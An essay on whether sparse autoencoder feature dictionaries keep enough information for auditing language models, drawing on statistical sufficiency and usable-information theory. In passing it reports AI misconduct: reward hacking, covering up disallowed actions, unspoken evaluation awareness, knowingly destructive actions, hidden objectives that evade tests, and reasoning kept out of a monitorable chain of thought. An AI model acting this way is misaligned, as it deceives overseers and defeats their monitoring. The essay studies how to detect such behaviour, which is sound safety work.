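# Sufficiency of interpretable features for auditing language models

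## Audits, activations and feature dictionaries

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. One of its uses is auditing, which means finding out, for example, whether a language model is handling a harmful request or has detected that it is being tested. An audit starts with a very long list of numbers that no person can read, so researchers often first translate it into a "dictionary" of features, each intended to match one concept that a person can name. This translation loses information, and whether the loss matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Statisticians use the theory of sufficient reductions to decide when a summary of some data keeps everything relevant to a given question.

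### Why look inside a model

For many purposes, an auditor can judge a model by what it writes and does, without examining its internals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural tests as good evidence about demographic bias or about whether a model has some capability. They object to using such tests to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so no number of clean transcripts can distinguish the two. Seth and Sankarapu also think interpretability is too immature to solve this problem on its own.

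Overseers used to be able to get partly around this difficulty by reading a model's "chain of thought", the text in which many models work through a hard problem before they answer. That text is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out the plans of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One reason it gives for the team's change of direction is the worry that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's other reasons include a run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigating such incidents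 often requires working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The update gives feature dictionaries mixed support. The team used to focus primarily on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, and dictionaries belong to that programme. The team now emphasises work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Demand for reading models' internals has therefore grown, but dictionaries have to prove useful for that purpose.

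### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of numbers called the activation, written X from here on. Researchers usually take X from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the residual stream is 2,048 numbers wide. No single number means much on its own, and the leading explanation, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

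If a concept has a direction, auditors can look for it with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the target Y (the answer to the audit's question) from X. The standard choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in X by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the weights requires labelled examples, such as activations from requests that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. A cruder method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the difference as the direction.

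The interpretability company Goodfire used the cruder recipe to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. To check what the direction means, the researchers looked up which passages of internet text activated it most (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests and not much else. This is some evidence that the direction tracks a general idea of gaming a measure, and not a quirk of the code examples that produced it. A successful probe still shows only that X contains the information, not that the model acts on it.

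### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe starts from a question. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions with no question in view. It has two parts. The encoder turns X into a code Z, a list of feature values that is much longer than X and almost entirely zeros:

Z = σ(WX + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative (and in some versions small) values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

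X̂ = DZ + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant vector. The reconstruction X̂ is therefore a weighted sum of a few of these directions plus c. The reconstruction error is e = X − X̂.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c over a large collection of activations to make this loss small:

‖X − X̂‖² + λ‖Z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared length of e. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature values to penalize the use of features, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large body of text spans very many concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them.

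Two variants are common. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values for each activation. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of the total size of their values.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token. At the sparsest setting of the smaller dictionary, about one feature in 200 is active. They measured the share of the variance in X that X̂ reproduces, and how much the model's text prediction worsens when X̂ replaces X in the middle of the computation. Allowing more active features barely changed the first measure but generally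 improved the second, so the share of variance reproduced is evidently a poor guide to how well the rest of the model works with a reconstruction. Neither the training loss nor the two measures involve an audit target Y, so a dictionary can do well on all three whether or not it is useful for a particular audit.

Training produces the features as numbered columns without names. To name one, researchers typically show another language model some texts on which the feature's value is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high-value texts have in common. They can then have a model mark which further texts contain that concept and measure how well the marks agree with the feature's values. Peng and colleagues list names such as "Byzantine Empire", "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia" and "Something that ends in 'it'".

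### What counts as an audit

Here, an audit has a stated question about a model's internal state, a decision that depends on the answer, and a level of error that the decision-maker will tolerate. For example, the question might be whether the model is handling a harmful request, and if it is, a person reviews the reply before it is sent. The operator might accept missing one harmful request in a hundred and delaying one harmless request in a thousand. The decision and the tolerated error determine how much loss is acceptable, because a loss matters only if it could change what happens next.

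Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions an overseer would like to ask, including whether a model is reward hacking on a given input and whether it has an objective it would not disclose. Auditors need to turn each question into a criterion that an experiment can test. This is fairly tractable for reward hacking, since reviewers can read a transcript and label it. Labels are harder to get for a hidden objective, because by assumption the model will not disclose it.

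Monitoring for a known target is the most settled kind of audit. Y stays fixed, labelled examples exist, and the check runs over everything the model does. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. Its probes caught cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed. Having a second language model judge every transcript is also slow and expensive, while a probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed. Developers also use this kind of monitoring during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, includes large-scale monitoring of internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. A dictionary used for monitoring has to match the performance of a plain probe on X.

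Assessing a model before release raises a broader set of questions, and the people deciding whether to release it will want reasons as well as scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's analyses of that model's internals also indicated that when it took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. When an audit finds evaluation awareness, the accompanying behavioural tests are less informative, because good conduct in a test the model has recognised is weaker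 evidence about its conduct elsewhere.

A search for unknown behaviour starts without a target Y. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for behaviours that the finetuning had planted. Auditors can also search with a feature dictionary. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start from transcripts that show concerning behaviour, pick out important features active in them, and can then run those features as probes over other transcripts. At that point the search has produced a target, and the work has become monitoring. Before then, there is no definite target for a code to preserve information about, which makes this kind of audit difficult for any theory of sufficiency.

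### Scoring a probe

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless requests 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful–harmless pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

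AUROC measures how well a probe ranks responses, but flagging them also requires a cut-off. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and that caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest ones. Even at those rates, if 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probes would raise about 10,000 false alarms to find 95 or more real cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the alarms are handled. A second automatic check could easily process that many, but a small team of human reviewers probably could not.

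A score also depends on the data used to compute it. Data are out of distribution when they come from a different source than the examples used to fit the probe or the dictionary. For a harmful-request probe fitted on short English questions about weapons, requests in Welsh for help with fraud are out of distribution. If the probe has in effect learned to detect the vocabulary of explosives, it will fail on those requests despite a high AUROC on the English questions. When a probe uses dictionary features, the data can be out of distribution for both the probe and the dictionary. For example, He and colleagues trained and evaluated their autoencoders on activations from educational web text. An auditor could fit a probe on codes for exactly the right kind of hostile chat and still depend on an encoder trained on little text of that kind.

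### Codes in place of activations

An auditor might still prefer the code Z to the activations X, because people can read codes, name their parts and argue over them. Suppose a probe on raw activations flags a student's chemistry question with a probability of 0.93. The only explanation available is a sum of 2,048 weighted numbers. A probe on the code also computes a weighted sum, but only over the 80 or so active features. If most of the total comes from "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia", the developer can reply that the student was asking about safety, and a reviewer can follow that argument and settle it.

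At 80 active features per token, a 500-token reply yields 40,000 feature values. Anthropic notes that many features concern syntax or particular words and have no bearing on safety. Someone has to select the features relevant to the audit question, and that selection can lose further information.

Using codes instead of activations may also reduce accuracy. The encoder computes Z from X alone, so Z cannot contain anything about Y that X lacks, and it may well contain less. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines. One compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks using Gemma-2-9B, and those fitted to codes did no better than those fitted to activations. After results of this kind, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are strongest at discovering concepts nobody had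 specified, and may be weaker for acting on concepts already known. This is awkward for auditors, because monitoring deals with known concepts and is also where a flagged user or developer may demand an explanation. But codes can fail to beat activations without being meaningfully worse, and an average over 113 tasks does not show how the two compare for any particular Y.

The code Z is sufficient for auditing a particular Y if an auditor who has Z can learn nothing more about Y from the activation X. Since X = DZ + c + e, the auditor can recover X from Z and the error e, so anything X adds to Z must come from e. The condition is therefore equivalent to e adding no information about Y beyond what Z already provides.

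A toy example shows that a small reconstruction error can contain the information an audit needs. Suppose each activation X has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of X with each direction and keeps only the largest result. For X = (3.4, 3.7), the results are 3.4, 3.7 and 5, so the code keeps the 5, the decoder rebuilds (3, 4), and the error e is (0.4, −0.3). For X = (2.6, 4.3), the results are 2.6, 4.3 and 5, so the code and the rebuilt vector are the same, but e is (−0.4, 0.3). In both cases the error is about 1 percent of the activation's squared length. If the first activation came from a harmful request and the second from a harmless one, no probe on the code could tell them apart, but the sign of the first number in e would. Now suppose instead that both came from harmful requests and that every harmless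 request produced an activation near (4, −3). Harmless requests would then activate the first feature and harmful ones the third, so the code would keep all the information the audit needed, even though the errors on the original two activations were unchanged.

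## What it means for a reduction to lose nothing

In the early 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the basic idea of when a summary can replace the original data. Later work on regression put this idea in the form an auditor needs.

### Sufficient reductions

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 100 times and gets 63 heads. The order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias, so the experimenter can keep only the count. Fisher called this kind of summary sufficient. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces the idea to a 1922 paper in which Fisher wrote that a statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Formally, a summary t of the data D is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if the distribution of D given t does not depend on θ.

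An auditor wants to predict an answer Y that varies from case to case, and not a fixed parameter such as the bias of a coin. Cook therefore defines a sufficient reduction for prediction. Let R(X) be any function of X. It is sufficient for Y if one of these statements holds, where ~ means "has the same distribution as" and ⊥ means "is independent of":

(i) X | (Y, R(X)) ~ X | R(X)

(ii) Y | X ~ Y | R(X)

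(iii) Y ⊥ X | R(X)

When X and Y are both random, each statement implies the other two. Let R(X) be the code Z, and let Y be harmfulness. Statement (i) then means that among activations with the same code, the harmful and harmless ones follow the same distribution, so a closer look at X cannot help to tell them apart. Statement (ii) means that for each request, someone who knows X and someone who knows only Z should assign the same probability of harm. Statement (iii) is the condition from the end of the previous section, that X adds no information about Y once the auditor has Z.

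Statement (i) does not depend on how common each answer is. A code that is exactly sufficient on a test set in which half the requests are harmful therefore stays sufficient in live traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful. This holds as long as harmful requests have the same distribution of activations in both places, and harmless requests do too.

A sufficient reduction can be a single number. If the activations from harmful and harmless requests follow two normal distributions with different means and the same covariance, one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in X is sufficient, and a linear probe can find it. A sufficient reduction can also be nonlinear. In an example from Cook, the two groups have the same mean and differ only in how widely they spread along one direction. The sufficient reduction is the square of the position along that direction, which no linear probe on X computes.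 If an auditor allows only linear reductions, the natural goal is the smallest sufficient set of directions, which statisticians call the central subspace.

Cook's definition also requires the reduction to be no longer than X. A code with 16,000 entries fails that requirement when X has 2,048, even if only 80 entries are non-zero. But the three statements don't depend on length, so they apply to codes without modification.

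They also leave out how well X can be rebuilt from the reduction. Long before sparse autoencoders existed, statisticians argued about whether a reduction that rebuilds X well also keeps its information about Y. Their argument concerned principal components analysis, which replaces X with its positions along the few directions where it varies most. Like autoencoder training, it ignores Y. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey conceded that a malicious person could always invent a Y that made the chosen directions look bad, but they did not think nature worked that way. David Cox saw no logical reason why Y should not depend on the least important component. Cook's reanalysis of data on ground wheat supports Cox. The data were used to predict protein content from the light reflected at six wavelengths, and Cook inferred that two linear combinations of the six measurements were sufficient. These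 combinations were most strongly related to the second, third and sixth components, and the sixth varies the least.

### Measuring what a code loses

Exact sufficiency either holds or fails, but an auditor also needs to know how badly it fails. Information theory provides a measure. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at X. For a yes/no target whose answer is yes with probability p, it is

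H(Y) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Uncertainty is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the further average reduction from learning X when Z is already known.

Since the encoder computes Z from X, someone who has X gains nothing from being given Z as well. The pair (X, Z) therefore carries I(X;Y) in total. The same total is also what Z carries plus what X adds to it, which gives

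I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)

The right-hand side is the information lost from the activation to the code. The left-hand side is zero exactly when statement (iii) holds. This quantity is the sufficiency gap for an ideal predictor, meaning how much better such a predictor could do with X than with Z alone.

Few people have a feel for a loss of 0.02 nats, so it helps to convert the gap into errors. For a yes/no target the conversion takes four steps:

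1. Let p be the probability of a yes given X, and q the probability given Z. The best guess from X is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and the best guess from Z with probability min(q, 1 − q).
2. These two error probabilities differ by at most |p − q|, because min(p, 1 − p) never changes faster than p does.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives |p − q| ≤ √(D/2), where D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far the two forecasts diverge.
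4. The average of D over all activations is I(X;Y|Z), and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

The result is

extra error ≤ √(I(X;Y|Z) / 2)

with the information in nats. A gap of 0.02 nats allows up to √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points of extra error.

*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) proves a more general bound for many kinds of loss, √(2·E[σ²(Y)]·I(X;Y|Z)), where σ² limits how widely the loss can vary. If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, σ² is 1/4 and the bound reduces to the one above. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) extends the bound to a Z that includes random noise, and replaces mutual information with other measures of divergence that sometimes give a tighter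 bound.

The bound of ten points for 0.02 nats can be almost exact. Suppose X always gives a 60–40 forecast, sometimes favoring yes and sometimes no, while Z always gives 50–50. The gap is then 0.0201 nats, and the lowest possible error rises from 40 percent with X to 50 percent with Z.

The error rate is a poor measure when the target is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the entropy of Y is only about 0.001 nats, so even a code that is always blank can lose no more than that. An auditor using the blank code would answer "harmless" every time and be wrong only once in 10,000 requests, but would miss every harmful one. The general bound can account for this because σ² may differ between harmful and harmless cases. If a miss counts as heavily as 1,000 false alarms and X predicts Y perfectly, the blank code has an expected loss of 0.1 units per request, and the bound allows about 0.23.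 If every mistake counts equally, those figures are 0.0001 and 0.023. An auditor who reports a small gap in nats therefore also needs to report how common the target is and how heavily a miss counts.

### A worked example

Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, each 1 or 0. The activation records both, so X = (A, B). The target is Y = A AND B, which is 1 only when both flips are 1. For example, A could stand for "the request mentions a dangerous chemical" and B for "the writer wants to hurt someone", with a request counting as harmful only if both are true. The code keeps A and drops B.

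Y is yes a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. X determines Y, so it carries all 0.811 bits. The code contains only A. When A = 0, the answer is no, and when A = 1, yes and no are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A = 1 in half the cases, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The code therefore carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about Y, which is 0.5 bits (0.347 nats) less than X carries.

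The lowest possible error is zero from X and 25 percent from the code, because an auditor who sees only the code has to guess when A = 1, which is half of cases, and gets half of those wrong. The bound allows an error of up to √(0.347/2), or about 42 percent.

Yet an auditor who flags every request with A = 1 catches every harmful one, while flagging half of all requests and one in three of the harmless ones. This code is good enough for an operator who must catch every harmful request and has a second automatic check that can handle half the traffic, even though the code has lost more than 60 percent of the information about Y. It is useless for the operator in the previous section, who would delay only one harmless request in a thousand.

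### One decision or every decision

A code that is not sufficient can still lose nothing for a particular purpose. For example, an activation might support a precise probability that each request is harmful, while the code preserves only whether that probability is above one half. This is all an auditor needs to make as few mistakes as possible, because the best guess depends only on whether the probability is above one half. But an auditor who wants to review every request above 1 percent can't tell which of the requests below one half to review, because the code gives the same value to requests at 0.1 percent and 40 percent.

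The statistician David Blackwell studied the general version of this comparison around 1950. In his terms, one source of observations is at least as informative as another if it allows results at least as good in every decision problem, whatever the available actions and losses. X always meets this standard relative to Z, because anyone with X can compute Z. Györfi and colleagues show that the best achievable loss from a reduction equals the best achievable loss from X for every loss function if and only if the reduction is sufficient.

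Cook's statement (i) helps explain why sufficiency is enough. Given a sufficient code, an auditor could draw a random activation from those that share the code, without knowing Y. The substitute would have the same relationship to Y as the real activation, so any decision rule designed for X would work equally well on it.

Sufficiency for every decision is a sensible goal for a dictionary that many people will use for unforeseen purposes. An audit with one known decision only needs a code that is sufficient for that decision, even if it fails for others. The error bound is useful because it limits how much worse a whole range of decisions can get when they are made from the code, but the harm to any one of them can be far smaller than the bound.

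### Why exact sufficiency is nearly free

A mathematical result makes sufficiency surprisingly easy to meet for language models, at least in theory. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token of the final layer. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.

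The proof applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chat models, with smooth activation functions and initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and a function with this property is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the two activations differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final activations. That probability stays zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps, because such steps do not map a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

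Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared activations for 100,000 prompts of ordinary text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. The threshold for calling two activations identical was one millionth, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which produced more than 343 billion pairs per model and no collisions. Someone who builds a model by hand can force a collision, for example by giving two words the same initial vector. The proof also does not cover weights rounded to a few bits, but no collisions appeared in the models tested with 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

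The theorem concerns only activations, so the following argument about codes is an inference from it. Two activations share a code only if they switch on the same features and give each one exactly the same value. For the values to match, the difference between the activations must be at right angles to the encoder's direction for every active feature. A model with a finite vocabulary and context length accepts finitely many prompts, so there are finitely many such differences, and an encoder direction with unrounded weights would be at right angles to one of them only by coincidence. With 80 active features, 80 such coincidences would have to occur together for two different activations to share a code.

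The toy example at the end of the previous section depended on a coincidence of this kind. The activations (3.4, 3.7) and (2.6, 4.3) differ by (0.8, −0.6), which is exactly perpendicular to the feature direction (0.6, 0.8), so both had a code of 5. If the direction had been (0.61, 0.79), the codes would have been 4.997 and 4.983.

There are two important exceptions. The first is when no feature is active, because the code is then all zeros and every activation that produces it looks the same. The second is rounding, because stored numbers have limited precision, which matters most when very few features are active. People round much more coarsely. A reviewer is likely to note that "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia" is strongly active and ignore the fourth digit.

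Apart from these exceptions, the code Z identifies the prompt, so in principle it determines every label that the text determines, such as whether a panel of reviewers would call a request harmful after reading it. Some labels depend on more than the text, such as what the writer intends to do. For these too, the activation X adds no information beyond Z, because a code that identifies the prompt also identifies the activation. The gap I(X;Y|Z) is therefore zero for every target Y.

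This standard is too easy to meet to be useful. The argument holds even for an untrained encoder, so a dictionary of random directions would pass as easily as one with meaningful features. The label is recoverable in the sense that a vast lookup table could map each exact list of feature values to a prompt and then to an answer, but no auditor has such a table. A probe that had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones by distinguishing a feature value of 4.997 from one of 4.983 would almost certainly fail on new examples.

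The theorem guarantees that only one prompt matches the observed activations, but finding that prompt can take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt one token at a time by testing candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. With a guided search, it recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small perfectly in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order was also perfectly accurate but took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model. They recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly at one setting, and 97.5 percent when they allowed more steps and five times as many candidates.

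### Information that a predictor can use

A realistic definition has to limit what the predictor can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's theory, the source of the definitions above, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the message is almost worthless to a reader who cannot.

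Their remedy is to name a class of predictors, V, and count only the information that members of the class can extract. V might contain all logistic regressions, or all neural networks of a given size. Each predictor f takes X and returns a probability for every possible answer. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

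Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f gave to the answer that turned out to be true, and E is the average over the population of cases. (If no predictor attains the minimum exactly, the formula uses the value that the best ones approach.) The usable information is the improvement over predictors that do not see X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If the target is numerical, the predictors are linear and the errors are normally distributed, it equals the R² of a regression multiplied by the variance of the target.

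Restricting the predictors also makes measurement feasible. Mutual information is hard to estimate when X has many dimensions, and here it has 2,048. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too complex, the error in estimating usable information from n labelled examples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The calculation is also familiar, since fitting a probe by minimising its log loss is already a search for the best f in V.

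Computation can increase usable information but not Shannon information, a difference that matters for dictionaries. Under the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase the Shannon information it carries about Y. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information, but it lets an ordinary reader predict the plans. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which can make existing information easier to use without creating any.

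A simple predictor can therefore do better with a code than with the activation. Suppose the activation X is 2 for requests about weapons, −2 for requests about fraud, and 0 for harmless requests. Half of all requests are harmless, and the two harmful kinds are equally common. The probability of harm that a logistic regression predicts from X can only rise or fall steadily as X increases, so it cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. By symmetry, the best weight on X is zero, and the usable information is 0 bits.

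The encoding Z = (max(0, X), max(0, −X)) uses one feature for positive values of X and one for negative values. Weapons requests become (2, 0), fraud requests (0, 2) and harmless requests (0, 0). A logistic regression on Z can add the two features and separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The decoder can rebuild X exactly by subtracting the second feature from the first. Since the mutual information with Y is 1 bit both before and after encoding, the predictor's entire gain comes from how Z arranges the information.

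*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a target Y in a highly nonlinear way can contain a great deal of information about Y but very little that a given class of predictors can use. A dictionary of random directions is likely to have this problem for most targets.

### What the activation adds to the code

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why the obvious way to compare X with Z, fitting one probe to each and subtracting the scores, can mislead. The paper, which studies grammar, considers a representation that records a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the words alone. The comparison would then suggest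 that the representation contributes nothing, although it holds exactly the information the words lack.

The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose a linear probe on the activation X catches requests about weapons and misses those about fraud, while a linear probe on the code Z does the reverse. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the scores tie, but the activation still adds information to the code, because a probe with access to both X and Z would catch both kinds. Equal scores on any of the 113 tasks mentioned earlier therefore would not show that the code was sufficient for that task.

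Conditional probing measures the addition directly. The auditor fits one probe to the code and the activation joined together, and another to the code joined to a list of zeros, then subtracts:

Score([Z; X]) − Score([Z; 0])

If the score is the negative of the average log loss, this difference estimates the conditional usable information,

I_V(X→Y | Z) = H_V(Y|Z) − H_V(Y|Z, X)

which is the counterpart of I(X;Y|Z) for a limited class of predictors. In principle it is never negative, because a probe can ignore X by giving it zero weight. An estimate can still come out below zero, since a probe with thousands of extra inputs may fit accidents of the training data. Whether a small positive value is real or due to chance is a matter for formal tests.

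In the weapons-and-fraud example with a single number, subtracting the separate scores gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which means the code is easier to use than the activation. The conditional measure is 0, so someone who has the code does not need the activation, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice of measure changed their conclusions about real models. They tested ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. By ordinary comparison, the first of these layers had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the decline between layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve such layers, the part-of-speech information that the words did not already supply lasted much deeper into the network than ordinary comparison suggested.

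The answer still depends on V, because X can add nothing to the code for one class of predictors and still add something for another. If a code left out both features in the single-number example, a linear predictor would gain nothing from X, but a predictor that could square X would gain a whole bit. Conversely, a code of random features may be exactly sufficient in Shannon's sense, yet a linear probe may still gain a lot from X because it can't extract the same information from the code. An auditor's claim that "the code is sufficient" is therefore incomplete unless the auditor names the class of predictors, since a different class can reverse the answer.

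### A definition an audit can use

From here on, a code is sufficient for a stated target, population and class of predictors, up to a stated margin. In symbols, if L_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach on the population from Z alone, the requirement is

L_V(Y|Z) − L_V(Y|Z, X) ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the sufficiency gap, and δ is the margin. With log loss, the gap is the conditional usable information. If V also includes every function, the gap becomes I(X;Y|Z). Györfi and colleagues use the term "δ-lossless" for a similar property, but theirs must hold for a whole class of loss functions and allows any predictor.

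The coin example shows why the definition must include the population. If an auditor tests the code only on requests from people who want to hurt someone, B is always 1, so Y equals A and a code that keeps only A is exactly sufficient. When ordinary users are included and B varies, the lowest error achievable with the same code is 25 percent, even though the encoder and the definition of harm haven't changed.

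The margin should depend on the decision the audit informs. An average loss suits some audits, but an operator who has fixed a false-alarm rate will care more about the number of extra misses at that rate. For example, an auditor might claim that on English-language chat requests from a given month, a logistic regression on the codes misses at most one percentage point more of the harmful requests than one on the codes and activations together, when each flags one in a thousand harmless requests. Someone else could test this claim by collecting the requests and fitting both probes.

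## What a sparse encoder discards

An auditor can use the encoder's formula, without collecting any data, to work out part of what a code discards. The rest depends on how real activations vary, which researchers have had to measure.

### Activations that share a code

Suppose the encoder switches on k features for an activation X that has d numbers. For each active feature j, the code records

z_j = w_j · X + b_j

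where w_j is that feature's row of the matrix W and b_j is its offset. This is one linear measurement of X. For an inactive feature i, the code records only a zero, which means that w_i · X + b_i did not exceed that feature's threshold (in a TopK encoder, the smallest value kept).

Many activations can satisfy the same k equations and inequalities. They form a convex set, so if two activations have the same code, every point on the straight line between them has it too. The equations fix at most k directions, which leaves at least d − k. X can move a short way along any of these remaining directions without changing the code, as long as no inactive feature sits exactly at its threshold. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) makes the same point about neural network layers that set negative values to zero. If fewer rows are active than the input has dimensions, some nearby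 inputs share an output.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a family that Google DeepMind released for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries it examines most closely switch on about 60 features per token at layer 20, where each activation has 3,584 numbers. Such a code fixes at most 60 directions and leaves at least 3,524 free. A wider dictionary with 60 active features has the same problem, because the extra features are inactive and contribute only inequalities. The free directions result from sparsity, since a layer of 16,000 random rows would switch on about 8,000 of them for a typical input, which is more than enough to determine the activation.

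This is consistent with the earlier argument that an exact code almost always identifies the prompt. Real prompts produce only isolated points in activation space, so the set of activations sharing a code usually contains just one such point. But a probe has to generalise from labelled examples to new requests with similar codes, and requests with similar codes can have activations that are far apart along the free directions.

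### When a free direction matters

A free direction harms an audit only if the target depends on it and the data still vary along it once the code is known. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the code keeps only x₁, and a request is harmful when x₂ is positive. Let both numbers be normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ. The best guess from the code is that x₂ has the same sign as x₁. This guess is right with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50 percent at a correlation of 0, 86 percent at 0.9 and about 95 percent at 0.99. If harm depended on x₁ instead, the code would be enough to identify every harmful request at any correlation. The 3,524 free directions therefore leave room for loss, but the actual loss depends on the target and the data.

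Z and e together determine X, so they are sufficient for every target. Any information the code Z loses must therefore be in e, which auditors normally ignore.

### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues were among the first to study the error e itself. Since X determines e, they asked how simple the relationship is. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted the best linear map from X to e on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. Across dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in e. The squared length of e was even more predictable. A linear function of X explained 70 to 95 percent of its variance in these dictionaries and in others for Llama 3.1 8B.

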